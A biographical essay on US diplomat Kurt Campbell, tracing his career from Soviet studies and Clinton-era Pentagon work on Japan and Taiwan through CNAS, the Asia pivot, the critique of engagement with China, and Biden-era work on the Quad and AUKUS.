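# Kurt Campbell: from co-founder of CNAS to Deputy Secretary of State

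## Education, the Pentagon and the founding of CNAS, to 2009

Kurt M. Campbell, born in California in 1957, is an American diplomat and strategist who has worked on Asia at the Pentagon under Bill Clinton, at the State Department under Barack Obama, and at the White House and again the State Department under Joe Biden. Between those posts he co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, and The Asia Group, a consulting firm.

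Campbell matters to US policy on China because he worked on two quite different versions of it. In the 1990s he defended engagement, the policy of widening trade and diplomatic ties with China, partly in the hope that China would become more open. The US pursued that policy from the 1970s to the 2010s. Campbell later wrote that engagement had failed to remake China, and under Biden he helped devise the policy of competition that followed. The journalist Bob Davis, who interviewed him in July 2023, thought his career followed the same arc as US-China relations.

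The dates before 1995 in this table are approximate, because his official biographies give the order of his early posts but few years.

| Years | Post | What the office does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | Officer, US Navy Reserve | Service on ships and on the staffs of the Joint Chiefs and the Chief of Naval Operations |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Associate professor, Harvard's Kennedy School | Teaching and research on public policy and international relations |
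| Early 1990s | White House Fellow and chief of staff (international), Treasury | The fellowship places people from outside government in senior federal offices |
| Before 1995 | Deputy special counselor to the president for NAFTA | Making the case for the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico |
| Before 1995 | Director, Democracy office, National Security Council (NSC) | The NSC is the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy |
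| 1995–2000 | Deputy assistant secretary of defense for Asia and the Pacific | Handles the Pentagon's alliances and military contacts in the region |
| 2000–2007 | Senior vice president, Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Directed the think tank's research on international security |
| 2007–2009 | Chief executive, CNAS | Ran the think tank he had co-founded |
| 2009–2013 | Assistant secretary of state for East Asian and Pacific affairs | Manages US relations with more than 20 countries |
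| 2013–2021 | Chairman and chief executive, The Asia Group | Advises companies on business and politics in Asia |
| 2021–2024 | NSC coordinator for the Indo-Pacific | Coordinated Asia policy from the White House; Biden created the post for him |
| 2024–2025 | Deputy secretary of state | Second-ranking official of the State Department |
| 2025– | Chairman, The Asia Group | As above |

### From Soviet studies to Asia

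Campbell trained as a specialist on the Soviet Union. As an undergraduate at the University of California, San Diego, he spent an exchange year in Soviet Armenia, at what was then called the University of Erevan. He earned a certificate there in music and political philosophy, according to CNAS's *Kurt M. Campbell*. He then went to Oxford on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for Americans to study in Britain. Marshall Scholars' *Kurt Campbell* lists him in the class of 1980. At Brasenose College he studied with Hedley Bull, a leading theorist of international order.

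His doctoral thesis, *Soviet policy towards South Africa* (1984), became a book of the same title in 1986. It covers some eighty years, from the Russian volunteers who fought for the Boers against Britain to the trade of his own day. Campbell disputed the view of some Western strategists that Moscow wanted southern Africa's minerals in order to deny them to the West. He found that the Soviet Union and South Africa, which had no diplomatic relations and denounced each other in public, often bargained tacitly to protect their shares of the world market, above all in diamonds. Richard Dale, reviewing the book in *Book Reviews* (1988), called it a model of scholarship and thought the chapters on minerals among its most original, but wanted more on failed Soviet attempts at espionage in South Africa. Campbell followed it with a shorter study, *Southern Africa in Soviet foreign policy* (1987),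 for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London.

In his *Confirmation Hearing Statement* (2009), Campbell told senators that he first worked on Asia as a naval officer at Yokosuka, the American base south of Tokyo, and then on the Joint Staff in Washington. He also taught at Harvard, where he was assistant director of the Center for Science and International Affairs. He recalled that while at the Treasury in the early 1990s, he watched Asia turn from a region of developing countries into a driver of the world economy.

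His next two jobs had little to do with the region. He joined the White House team that argued for NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, and then ran the NSC's Democracy office, a post listed in both the Clements Center's *The Honorable Kurt Campbell* and the Aspen Security Forum's *Kurt Campbell*. He moved to the Pentagon in 1995, according to the Carnegie Council's *Kurt Campbell*, and stayed five years.

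### Okinawa and the alliance with Japan

Campbell arrived at the Pentagon when the US alliance with Japan was in trouble. The Soviet threat that had justified the alliance was gone, and in September 1995 three American servicemen raped a schoolgirl on Okinawa, the southern island where US forces occupied about 58,000 acres. The two governments set up a Special Action Committee on Okinawa to ease the burden on the islanders while keeping the same military capability.

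In April 1996 they announced that the United States would return the Marine air station at Futenma, in the middle of a crowded city. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Return Okinawa Base to Japanese* described the base as the national symbol of an unpopular American presence. In the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing* (1996), an unnamed Pentagon official told reporters that the US could not renew the alliance without first dealing with Okinawa, and that it would not cut its 47,000 troops in Japan or its 100,000 in the region. Days later Clinton and Prime Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto issued a joint declaration that made regional stability the alliance's new purpose and named no enemy. In 1997 the two governments revised their guidelines for defence cooperation to cover crises around Japan as well as attacks on it.

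Under the final Okinawa plan of December 1996, the United States would return 21 percent of the land its forces used there, about 12,000 acres, within five to seven years, as Kozaryn (1996) reported for the Defense Department. The Marines would leave Futenma only once a replacement existed that kept the airfield's "critical military functions" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *The SACO Final Report on Futenma Air Station*, 1996). The replacement was to be elsewhere on Okinawa, and the plan stalled over that location. In November 2014 Takeshi Onaga won the island's governorship on a promise to oppose the plan, with 360,820 votes to the incumbent's 261,076 (*The Futenma Relocation Controversy and Okinawa's Gubernatorial Election*).

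It is hard to establish how much of this was Campbell's work. His office covered Japan and its bases, and a Japanese newspaper article translated by Watching America describes him as deeply involved in the Okinawa question, both as an official and later as a researcher. But Defense Secretary William Perry and Ambassador Walter Mondale made the public announcements, and the 1996 documents do not show who drafted what.

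### The Taiwan Strait crisis

The crisis with China is better documented. In June 1995 Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, spoke at Cornell University, and the following month China began firing missiles into the East China Sea. Between 8 and 15 March 1996, just before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, China launched four short-range ballistic missiles into waters near the ports of Keelung and Kaohsiung, according to the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts* (2015). On 10 and 11 March the United States announced that it was sending two aircraft carriers, the *Independence* and the *Nimitz*, to waters near Taiwan.

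Campbell's part in the episode is known mainly from what he said afterwards. In a Frontline interview for American public television in autumn 2001, he called it his personal Cuban missile crisis and remembered nights spent reviewing intelligence and briefing senior officials. He said one worry was that China might move against one of the small islands that Taiwan holds within a few miles of the mainland. He thought it became clear about halfway through that Beijing had miscalculated and was starting to back down. He declined to say what Washington would have done had the missiles continued, and he did not say who had proposed sending the carriers.

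He also said that Beijing had received the American message well, but by his own estimate the number of Chinese missiles aimed at Taiwan rose from 40 or 50 during the crisis to more than 300 by 2001. In 2023 he told Davis that China's great military build-up began in earnest in 1996 and 1997, after the crisis. The carriers may have ended the confrontation, but they did not persuade China to stop arming, and the humiliation may have given it a reason to arm faster.

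### Engagement and the maritime agreement

Even so, the administration drew closer to Beijing. In May 1998, a month before Clinton travelled to China, Campbell made the case for a policy of "comprehensive engagement" to a House committee. His testimony, *Statement by Dr. Kurt Campbell* (1998), defined the policy's purpose as bringing China into the international system as a responsible participant. The Pentagon's eight aims in its contacts with the Chinese military included making that military more open about itself, showing it what American forces could do, keeping senior officers talking in times of tension and reducing the risk of accidents.

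Campbell told the committee that engagement was not accommodation, and cited the 1996 carrier deployment as proof. He said the US would continue to sell Taiwan defensive weapons, though none that might provoke an arms race, and would not improve relations with Beijing at Taiwan's expense. He based the case for engagement on stability and China's behaviour abroad. He did not promise that contact would make China democratic, which is relevant to his later criticism that too much had been expected of engagement. Because the testimony was a prepared statement of government policy, it is poor evidence of what he privately hoped for.

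The most concrete product of those military contacts was a maritime safety agreement, which Campbell said in the 2023 interview he "helped negotiate". According to the Congressional Research Service chronology, the Pentagon handed over a draft in December 1996, during a visit by China's defence minister, Chi Haotian. The two sides initialled the text in December 1997, at talks led by Under Secretary of Defense Walter Slocombe, and Chi and Defense Secretary William Cohen signed it in Beijing in January 1998. Those entries do not mention Campbell, but that hardly disproves his account, since such chronologies list heads of delegation and his office would normally have done much of the preparation. The chronology does record that in autumn 1996 he met researchers from institutes tied to China's security ministry and its army.

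The two countries signed a modest agreement. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) provided for a yearly meeting of two or three days led by an admiral or general from each side, working groups of specialists, and special meetings when both sides agreed to hold them. Suggested topics included search and rescue and how ships should communicate when they meet. The agreement set no rules for how ships or aircraft must behave, and either side could withdraw on three months' notice.

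The first full meeting took place in July 1998. Ten months later, NATO aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and China suspended all military contacts. In November 1999, Campbell flew to Beijing with Marine general Michael Hagee to discuss resuming them, and the second full meeting followed in mid-2000. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, the kind of accident the talks were meant to prevent. China held the American crew for 11 days. The two sides did not hold a special meeting under the agreement until September.

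Campbell has since been frank about the limits of such arrangements. *Inside the Ring* (Gertz, 2014) reports that at a Washington event in January 2014 he asked why nearly two decades of talks on maritime rules had achieved so little. He said that China did not want to expose the weaknesses of its forces and that the Communist Party did not trust its officers to speak freely. Most of all, Beijing wanted American forces to operate less often near its coast, and safety rules would only make them more confident there, like "giving seatbelts to speeders". He used nearly the same image with Davis nine years later. If he is right, better drafting in 1998 would not have helped much, because China saw some benefit in the danger.

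### CSIS, CNAS and the books

Campbell left government in 2000 for CSIS, a large Washington think tank, where he directed the international security programme. He also founded StratAsia, a small consultancy. His books from these years covered subjects well beyond Asia. *To Prevail* (2001), which he wrote with Michèle Flournoy and other CSIS colleagues after the attacks of 11 September, argued that a campaign against terrorism would be long and that military force could be only one part of it. *The Nuclear Tipping Point* (2004), which he edited with Robert Einhorn and Mitchell Reiss, warned that countries which had given up nuclear weapons might reconsider, and that one country's reversal could lead others to follow.

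Campbell wrote *Hard Power* (2006), a book about party politics as much as defence, with Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. Both men were Democrats and wrote largely for their own party. They argued that voters had trusted Republicans more on national security since the Vietnam War, and that the failures in Iraq gave Democrats a chance to change that. In their view, Democrats had to become fluent in military matters and offer their own plans for Iraq, the size of the army, nuclear proliferation and the rise of China, not just attack George W. Bush.

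Campbell and Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007, and it looks very much like an attempt to put that argument into practice. Flournoy, who had also served in Clinton's Pentagon, became president. Campbell became chief executive while continuing to direct the Aspen Strategy Group, a bipartisan forum on foreign policy. CNAS also presented itself as bipartisan, and set out to produce practical defence policy and train younger specialists.

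CNAS gained influence quickly, mostly through staff who joined the Obama administration. Within six months of the inauguration, Flournoy was running policy at the Pentagon with James Miller, also from CNAS, as her deputy. Their colleague Colin Kahl was handling the Middle East there, and Campbell was at the State Department. This was remarkable for a two-year-old think tank, and it drew the objection that the same people were writing policy, raising money from companies with a stake in it, and then taking office. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that studies federal appointments, argued in a 2021 report that CNAS had recommended spending that would benefit defence contractors among its donors. CNAS's stated policy is to take no institutional positions and keep sole editorial control of its work. That policy addresses the charge that donors buy conclusions better than the worry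 that they influence which questions its researchers study.

Campbell published two more books in 2008. *Climatic Cataclysm*, which he edited, treated climate change as a security problem and considered three increasingly severe scenarios, whose effects included migration and conflict. *Difficult Transitions*, written with James Steinberg, Clinton's former deputy national security adviser, examined why new presidents so often stumble abroad in their first months, as John F. Kennedy did at the Bay of Pigs and Clinton did in Somalia. Campbell and Steinberg blamed campaign promises, slow appointments, and the urge to reverse the previous president's policies. They advised choosing the national security team early, planning before election day, and resisting pressure for quick results in the first hundred days. Steinberg became deputy secretary of state in January 2009.

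In June 2009, Campbell appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as Obama's nominee for assistant secretary. Senator Richard Lugar, the committee's senior Republican, noted that the job covered countries with more than two billion people and thought that a Pentagon background might help in it (*Opening Statement by Senator Richard G. Lugar*, 2009). Campbell called alliances the bedrock of American policy in Asia. He also promised to widen cooperation with China and further its "integration into the international system", which was nearly what he had told the House eleven years earlier.

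## The pivot to Asia and the turn against engagement, 2009–2021

Campbell took over the State Department's East Asia bureau in the summer of 2009, but the policy he is best known for had no name until late 2011. That October Hillary Clinton, Obama's secretary of state, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the United States should turn from Iraq and Afghanistan towards the Pacific. A month later Obama told Australia's parliament that cuts in American defence spending would not come at Asia's expense. The pivot to Asia, which officials later called the rebalance, meant shifting diplomatic, military and economic attention towards the region.

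Much of the new diplomacy concerned Southeast Asia. Earlier administrations had declined to sign the friendship treaty of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's ten-country bloc, but the United States signed it in July 2009. It then posted a resident ambassador to ASEAN. In November 2011 Obama became the first American president to attend the East Asia Summit, a yearly meeting of the region's leaders.

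The military changes were smaller than the publicity suggested. Up to 2,500 Marines would rotate through Darwin in northern Australia, the Navy would keep a few coastal combat ships in Singapore, and the Pentagon would put 60 percent of the fleet in the Pacific by 2020, up from about half. The large garrisons in Japan and South Korea stayed where they were.

In trade, the pivot relied on the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), an agreement among twelve countries, not including China, to cut tariffs and set common rules on matters such as state-owned companies and data. The Bush administration had taken the first steps towards joining in 2008.

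Campbell's part in the pivot was the diplomacy, so the common description of him as its architect is only partly right. Obama approved the policy, Clinton made the public case for it, and the NSC staff under Tom Donilon coordinated it. The Pentagon and the US Trade Representative ran the military and trade parts. Campbell had day-to-day charge of relations with countries from North Korea to Myanmar, as Rothkopf wrote in *The Debacle That Wasn't* (2012), and he did much of the negotiating himself.

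### Myanmar

For two decades Washington had tried to isolate Myanmar's military rulers with sanctions. A 2009 review concluded that this had not changed their behaviour, and the administration decided to talk to the generals while keeping the sanctions in place. Campbell went to Myanmar that November, the most senior American visitor in 14 years. He met the prime minister, Thein Sein, and the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi, who was under house arrest. The talks produced little at first. Campbell returned in May 2010 and publicly criticised the generals' plans for an election, which the army's party won that November.

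The generals freed Suu Kyi days after the vote, and Thein Sein became president of a nominally civilian government in March 2011. Clinton visited that December, the government released hundreds of prisoners in January 2012, and Suu Kyi's party won 43 of the 45 seats at stake in by-elections in April. Washington eased sanctions and sent its first ambassador in more than 20 years, and Obama visited in November.

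How much American diplomacy contributed to Myanmar's reforms is disputed. The generals had published a plan for a managed transition in 2003, and their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army, so the basic design predates Campbell's first trip. They also wanted to depend less on China. The American offer probably made reform faster and more rewarding, but it did not start it. Human rights groups objected that Washington gave up its leverage too early. Their case looked stronger after 2017, when the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims into Bangladesh, and stronger still after it seized power outright in February 2021.

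### Chen Guangcheng

Chen Guangcheng, a blind, self-taught lawyer, spent four years in prison after exposing forced abortions under China's family-planning policy. Local officials in Shandong province then confined him and his family to their home. He escaped in April 2012, and on 25 April an associate asked the US embassy in Beijing for help. Clinton herself reportedly gave the order to fetch him from the city's streets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Diplomacy Over Chinese Legal Advocate Chen Guangcheng* (2012).

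The timing was terrible because Clinton was due in Beijing on 3 May for the two governments' main annual talks. The Los Angeles Times' *Dissident Chen Guangcheng's case complicates U.S.-China ties* (2012) reported that Campbell flew in on 29 April. He joined the ambassador, Gary Locke, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh. They faced ten Chinese officials, of whom only the vice foreign minister, Cui Tiankai, spoke. William Wan of the *Washington Post* reported that the Americans learned days later that one of the silent officials came from the Ministry of State Security.

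Chen had not asked for exile. Under the deal Campbell and Koh negotiated, China promised to treat him humanely, reunite him with his family and not return him to house arrest in Shandong. American diplomats would check on him from time to time, according to Brookings. On 2 May he left the embassy for a Beijing hospital, and the deal collapsed within hours. The U.S. Department of State's *Press Reaction to Departure of Chen Guangcheng from U.S. Embassy Beijing* (2015), an internal summary released later, records that the official version went unchallenged until reporters who had reached Chen wrote that threats to his family had forced him to leave.

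Chen now wanted to leave China. When Clinton raised this on 4 May, Chinese officials considered it a betrayal of what the Americans had told them over 30 hours of talks. "I don't want to talk to him anymore," Cui said, gesturing at Campbell, according to an account in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The two governments still reached an agreement, and Chen flew to New York on 19 May to take up a place at New York University.

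Some members of Congress thought the State Department had been too trusting. According to the Congressional Research Service, department officials replied that Chen had consistently said, while in the embassy, that he wanted to stay in China. Chen makes a more personal complaint in his 2015 memoir, excerpts of which the Independent Chinese PEN Center republished. He says Campbell swore on the names of his own mother and children that he and Locke would fetch Chen's family, and asked Chen for a statement praising American help. The State Department denied passing on any threat of violence, but acknowledged telling Chen that his family would go back to Shandong if he stayed in the embassy. Chen may have taken that as a threat, since his guards had beaten his wife.

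Rothkopf, who had known Campbell for almost 20 years, defended the episode as successful improvisation. The outcome supports his view, but the first deal was poor because it depended on Chinese promises that the Americans could not enforce once Chen left the embassy.

### Scarborough Shoal

A few weeks later Campbell was relying on another unwritten Chinese assurance, this time over Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs around a lagoon about 120 nautical miles off the Philippine coast. China, Taiwan and the Philippines all claim the shoal, and the Philippines controlled it until 2012. On 10 April of that year, sailors from the Philippine navy's largest ship boarded Chinese fishing boats there, and two Chinese surveillance vessels arrived in time to prevent arrests. According to a case study by CSIS, Campbell's former employer, Manila then replaced its warship with a coast guard vessel, early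 talks failed, and China kept adding ships. By 21 May, five Chinese cutters and more than a dozen trawlers faced two Philippine vessels.

Manila wanted to know whether its defence treaty with the United States covered the shoal. At a meeting in Washington on 30 April, American officials reaffirmed the alliance but did not answer. Beijing and Manila were hardly speaking through normal channels, so Campbell became the go-between. On 1 June he met Fu Ying, China's vice foreign minister for Asia, at a hotel in Virginia. On 15 June the Philippines withdrew its last two ships, officially because of a typhoon. Chinese ships stayed or soon came back, and by July they were reportedly chasing Filipino fishermen away.

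In the usual American and Philippine account, China broke a deal over Scarborough Reef. Ely Ratner, who had worked on the State Department's China desk, wrote in The National Interest's *Learning the Lessons of Scarborough Reef* (2013) that American officials "brokered what they thought was a deal" for both sides to leave, and that China ignored the deadline. Albert del Rosario, the Philippine foreign secretary at the time, was blunter. The Manila Bulletin's *Former DFA chief claims China 'deceitfully breached' a US-brokered agreement* (2021) quotes him as saying that all ships were to leave by a set hour. President Benigno Aquino had made the same accusation in 2016, according to Marine Link's *Aquino*.

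Fu denies this in her account, *Huangyan Dao* (2023), which takes its title from the Chinese name for the shoal. She says she told Campbell she had no authority to promise anything. She also says they discussed only the lagoon. She thought the Chinese patrol boats would have no reason to stay in the lagoon if the Philippine boats left it, but that China would go on guarding the surrounding waters. Campbell telephoned on 3 June to say the Philippine boats had gone.

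CSIS found that some of those present were unsure whether the two sides had agreed on anything. Antonio Trillanes, a Philippine senator who ran a separate back channel to Beijing, told its researchers that "there was never a commitment for a total pullout". *Chinese vessels withdraw from disputed area of the South China Sea*, a China Economic Review news report from that summer, also described a verbal agreement to leave the lagoon.

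All these witnesses have reputations to protect, and nobody has produced a written agreement. Most likely, Fu took "withdrawal" to mean leaving the lagoon, Manila took it to mean leaving the whole shoal, and the misunderstanding grew as Campbell carried messages between them. This doesn't excuse Beijing, which used the confusion to take control of the shoal and has kept it, but it makes it hard to prove that Beijing simply broke a promise. Manila took China to international arbitration in January 2013 and won on most points in 2016, but China rejected the ruling.

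### *The Pivot* and its critics

Campbell left government in February 2013 for his consulting business and set out the full case in *The Pivot: The Future of American Statecraft in Asia* (2016). He argued that Asia would matter more than any other region in this century and that the United States had never given it enough attention. He wrote of Asia's "operating system", meaning the alliances, trade arrangements and rules, such as freedom of navigation and the peaceful settlement of disputes, that had kept the region peaceful and made it rich. He thought the United States should strengthen that system by linking its alliances to one another, courting India and Southeast Asia, and passing the TPP. He wanted China policy to be one part of a wider Asia policy.

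Critics said the pivot had too few resources. Congress imposed automatic defence cuts in 2013, and that October a government shutdown made Obama miss summits he had promised to attend. The Navy's plan to base 60 percent of its ships in the Pacific meant less because the fleet was smaller. The worst failure was the TPP, which twelve governments signed in February 2016 but Congress never voted on. Donald Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. Campbell mostly agreed with the critics, and his book is largely a plea to complete the pivot.

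Campbell disagreed that the pivot had needlessly provoked Beijing. The political scientist Robert Ross argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that it fed China's insecurity and made China less cooperative, and Fu later wrote that it had probably encouraged Manila at Scarborough Shoal. Campbell replied that closer contact with Beijing was part of the policy, and that Asian governments had asked for a larger American presence. The record at the shoal partly supports him. Fu's own history lists Philippine seizures of Chinese boats nearby in 1997 and 1998, so the boarding in April 2012 hardly showed new boldness. Fu's point about China's reaction is harder to dismiss, since Ratner also reports that Chinese officials blamed the pivot at the time.

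The other complaint was that the pivot neglected the Middle East and Europe. This seemed more serious after Russia seized Crimea and the Islamic State took Mosul in 2014. Campbell answered that the United States was correcting an imbalance and could bring European allies into its Asia policy. In practice, those crises took time and money away from Asia, so the Middle East hurt the pivot more than the reverse.

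### "The China Reckoning"

In *The Pivot*, Campbell still hoped to shape China's rise. Two years later, he and Ratner argued in "The China Reckoning," published in *Foreign Affairs*, that Washington had consistently overestimated its power to do so. They compared four expectations behind engagement with the results.

| What US officials expected | What Campbell and Ratner found by 2018 |
|---|---|
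| Trade would open China's economy | The state kept its hold on industry and favoured Chinese firms |
| Growth and foreign contact would loosen political control | The Communist Party tightened it, above all under Xi Jinping |
| American military strength would discourage China from competing | China built forces to keep the US military at a distance, and bases in the South China Sea |
| Membership of international bodies would win China over to the US-led order | China joined them, but opposed the US alliance system and set up institutions of its own |

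They blamed free traders, diplomats and hawks alike. They advised Washington to stop basing policy on what China might become. It should concentrate on its own strength and that of its allies, rather than try to transform China or to isolate and weaken it. They approved of Trump's willingness to question old assumptions, but warned that his policies risked being "confrontational without being competitive".

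That summer the magazine printed six replies, with Campbell and Ratner's answer, as Wang, Roy and colleagues' *Did America Get China Wrong?* (2018). The most damaging reply came from J. Stapleton Roy, ambassador to Beijing from 1991 to 1995, who said that engagement had never aimed to remake China. He argued that presidents based their policy on interests, even though they talked about values in public. Nixon and the officials who established diplomatic relations in the late 1970s wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Roy, who had taken part in the secret negotiations to establish relations, said that "gauzy dreams of Chinese democracy" had not driven them.

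Roy is convincing about the Cold War, but much less so about the 1990s. Joseph Nye, who supervised the Pentagon's Asia strategy in 1994, wrote in the same issue that the West had bet on China moving towards democracy and a market economy. Scholars at the time expected a growing middle class to demand more freedom once incomes neared $10,000 a head. Clinton used such arguments in public when he asked Congress to normalise trade with China in 2000. Campbell and Ratner conceded that policy had many motives, and Roy's objection does not refute their narrower claim that these assumptions were more than rhetoric, particularly after the Cold War.

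Nye also pointed out that the Clinton administration had renewed the alliance with Japan as an "insurance policy" in case the bet failed. This was awkward for Campbell in particular, because he had worked on that alliance. His 1998 testimony to Congress had also not promised a democratic China. His record is evidence that at least some of the people who ran engagement were less naive than the essay implied. Campbell and Ratner answered that they had never called officials naive, and that the expectations had been modest and often reasonable at the time.

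Thomas Christensen, who had held a senior Asia post at the State Department under George W. Bush, and Patricia Kim listed what engagement had achieved, including Chinese pressure on Iran and North Korea. They also pointed out that although Campbell and Ratner called the old policy a failure, they recommended a strong presence in Asia and no needless confrontation, which every administration since Nixon's had favoured. Campbell and Ratner replied that they had wanted to question assumptions rather than propose specific policies.

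Aaron Friedberg, a former adviser to Vice President Dick Cheney, criticized the essay from the other side, writing that it left out the many people who had warned about China. Campbell and Ratner accepted this but said that the warnings had never prevailed. Wang Jisi, a scholar in Beijing, praised their self-criticism but observed that Chinese experts were just as disillusioned with the United States. He worried that American hawks and liberals now agreed that China was a rival.

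### From criticism to a strategy

Campbell and Jake Sullivan, a former aide to Clinton and Biden, supplied the missing policy in *Competition Without Catastrophe* (2019). They complained that "strategic competition" had become a slogan, which Trump's officials used without saying what the United States was competing for or what winning would mean. They defined competition as "a condition to be managed rather than a problem to be solved". They expected the rivalry to last whoever governed in Beijing, and wanted the United States to coexist with China on terms that favoured American interests.

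This ruled out two popular alternatives. One was to contain China in the hope that it would collapse as the Soviet Union had. Campbell and Sullivan thought this repeated engagement's mistake of assuming that American pressure could transform China. They also saw China as a harder opponent than the Soviet Union, since no American rival in the twentieth century had reached 60 percent of US output and China had passed that mark in 2014. The other alternative was a grand bargain that conceded Asia to Beijing, which would sacrifice allies for promises that nobody could enforce.

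The essay's military proposals broke with older American thinking. It accepted that the United States would probably not recover its dominance in the western Pacific, and argued that this was not necessary. The United States could deter China with cheaper weapons, such as drones and missile submarines, and spend less on aircraft carriers. The essay also called for detailed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, modelled on the US-Soviet agreement of 1972. Campbell had helped negotiate a much weaker agreement with China in the 1990s and had since explained why China resisted such rules. The essay suggested, without much evidence, that a stronger China might now worry less about them.

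Campbell and Sullivan discussed artificial intelligence mostly as an economic issue. They wanted far more public money for AI research and computing power, and tighter limits on technology trade with China where national security or human rights were at stake, with everything else left open. Governments later called this approach derisking, as opposed to decoupling, which cuts trade broadly. Campbell and Sullivan warned that if Washington acted without its allies or restricted too much, it would drive other countries towards China and cut itself off from foreign talent. They also urged the United States to start shaping norms for AI and autonomous weapons immediately.

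Campbell and Sullivan argued that Washington had tended to seek cooperation first, which let Beijing demand concessions in return. They wanted Washington to compete first, offer cooperation afterwards, and refuse to trade American interests for help on climate change or pandemics. The essay's weak point is its goal of "favorable terms", which can justify almost any level of competition, and Campbell and Sullivan gave no test for when the terms would be good enough.

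Before returning to office, Campbell wrote his last essays with Rush Doshi, a China scholar at Brookings. *The China Challenge Can Help America Avert Decline* (2020) argued that rivalry with China could push Americans to repair their own country. *How America Can Shore Up Asian Order* appeared in January 2021, the week news broke of Campbell's appointment to Biden's NSC. Sullivan was already Biden's choice for national security adviser, and Doshi soon joined the NSC staff.

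Campbell and Doshi's January essay drew on Henry Kissinger's study of European diplomacy after Napoleon to argue that a regional order lasts if no country can dominate it and its members consider it legitimate. They thought China was undermining both conditions through its military build-up and economic coercion, and that Trump had made matters worse by threatening to withdraw troops from allied countries and skipping regional meetings. They proposed arming Asian states with the same cheap deterrent weapons and giving Beijing a place in the order if it followed the rules. They wanted allies to work together in small groups, each formed for one problem, such as technology standards or supply chains, because they believed a grand coalition against China would never hold. They also endorsed a "managed decoupling", which went somewhat further than the selective limits of 2019.

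Southeast Asian scholars were not persuaded. Evan Laksmana, an Indonesian political scientist, argued in *There are many orders* that the region had never had one agreed operating system and was used to living without one. Its governments cared most about their standing at home, which often depended on Chinese trade and investment. He added that the trouble had not begun with Trump, since many in the region remembered how the United States had ignored the rules during its war on terror. He expected most Southeast Asian governments to keep dealing with both powers, however skilfully Washington built its coalitions.

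## Competition through alliances and talks with China on AI, 2021–2025

Campbell returned to the White House in January 2021 in a newly created job. Biden's team called him the "Indo-Pacific coordinator", after apparently rejecting "Asia czar", Fortune (2021) reported. According to The Irrawaddy, which cited the *Washington Post*, he would broadly manage the NSC's directorates for China and the parts of Asia. One official could therefore deal with India, Japan and China together, though he still needed the departments to carry out White House decisions.

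Campbell told Davis that the administration began with a long review of relations with China, which concluded that Beijing thought the United States was declining fast and meant to speed up the decline. As Campbell and Sullivan had recommended in 2019, Washington would first invest at home and work with its allies, then deal with Beijing from that position. In the Lowy Institute's *In Conversation*, a December 2021 interview, Campbell said Xi had gathered so much power that only talks at the top could now get much done. He later told Davis about a walk with a Chinese diplomat, a close friend, who said they could still talk about grandchildren and sports but not about some of the things they used to discuss.

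### The Quad

The four Quad countries first worked together on relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. The group lapsed a few years later, and Trump's officials revived it. Campbell recalled that they had trouble issuing joint statements and could not always use the name. Biden made it a forum for heads of government, who met by video in March 2021 and in person at the White House that September. They set up working groups on vaccines, climate and technology. In 2022 they agreed to share tracking data to help countries in the region spot illegal fishing boats and other suspicious ships.

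VOA credited Campbell with revamping the Quad, while Newsday said he had helped Biden reinvigorate it. Newsday's version fits better with Campbell's own account, in which Biden pushed his staff every day to get the group going. China's actions also helped the Quad. Indian and Chinese troops fought a deadly battle on their disputed border in June 2020, and Campbell said in *Kurt Campbell on Grand Strategy*, a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, that China's conduct there had put India off a closer technology partnership with Beijing.

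Critics thought the Quad produced more meetings than results. At their first meeting, the leaders promised to finance production of a billion vaccine doses in India by the end of 2022. India stopped exporting vaccines that spring to fight its own outbreak, and the plan fell far short. When Davis suggested that India had always been a disappointing partner, Campbell said he "could not disagree more" and called India the United States' most important partner. New joint work on jet engines and other military technology supported his view. But India is not an ally, kept buying Russian oil after the invasion of Ukraine, and has not promised to help in a war over Taiwan.

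### AUKUS

On 15 September 2021 Biden and the prime ministers of Australia and the United Kingdom announced the AUKUS agreement. The United States would share its nuclear submarine propulsion technology with Australia, having previously shared it only with Britain, in 1958. Nuclear submarines can travel farther than diesel ones and stay submerged much longer. Under a plan from March 2023, Australia would buy at least three American submarines from the early 2030s and later build its own to a British design. The second part of the agreement covers joint work on military technology, including AI, cyber operations and hypersonic missiles. Campbell said that other countries might join that part, but not the submarine programme.

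Campbell's role in AUKUS is better documented than his role in the Quad. Michael Fullilove, the Lowy Institute's director, told Campbell that he had played a critical role in the negotiations. The host of a public event called Campbell and Admiral Michael Gilday the "driving forces" of AUKUS, according to a U.S. Navy transcript. The White House then hired James Miller, Campbell's former colleague at CNAS, to run an 18-month study of how to get Australia its submarines.

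France was furious because Australia had cancelled a huge contract for French diesel submarines and because France, which has territories and troops in the Pacific, learned of the new agreement only hours before the announcement. It recalled its ambassadors from Washington and Canberra, and Biden later admitted that the handling had been clumsy. When Fullilove asked whether Australia had managed its side of the announcement well, Campbell did not answer and talked instead about the work under way to repair relations with France. In the same interview he said the United States could not succeed in Asia through "faux consultation" with its allies, though France had not been consulted about the agreement.

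Some Australians objected for other reasons. Paul Keating, a former prime minister, compared sending eight submarines against China to throwing toothpicks at a mountain. Others feared that Australia would lose the freedom to stay out of an American war, especially after Campbell spoke of a "melding" of the three countries' forces. He assured Fullilove that he meant shared training and crews, and that Australia would remain sovereign. But in April 2024 he said that submarines from several countries could strike from long distances in close coordination, "including in cross-strait circumstances", according to the Washington Examiner's *AUKUS nuclear submarines could help Taiwan in war with China, US says* (2024). The remark was awkward for the Australian government, which maintained that it had made no promise to fight over Taiwan.

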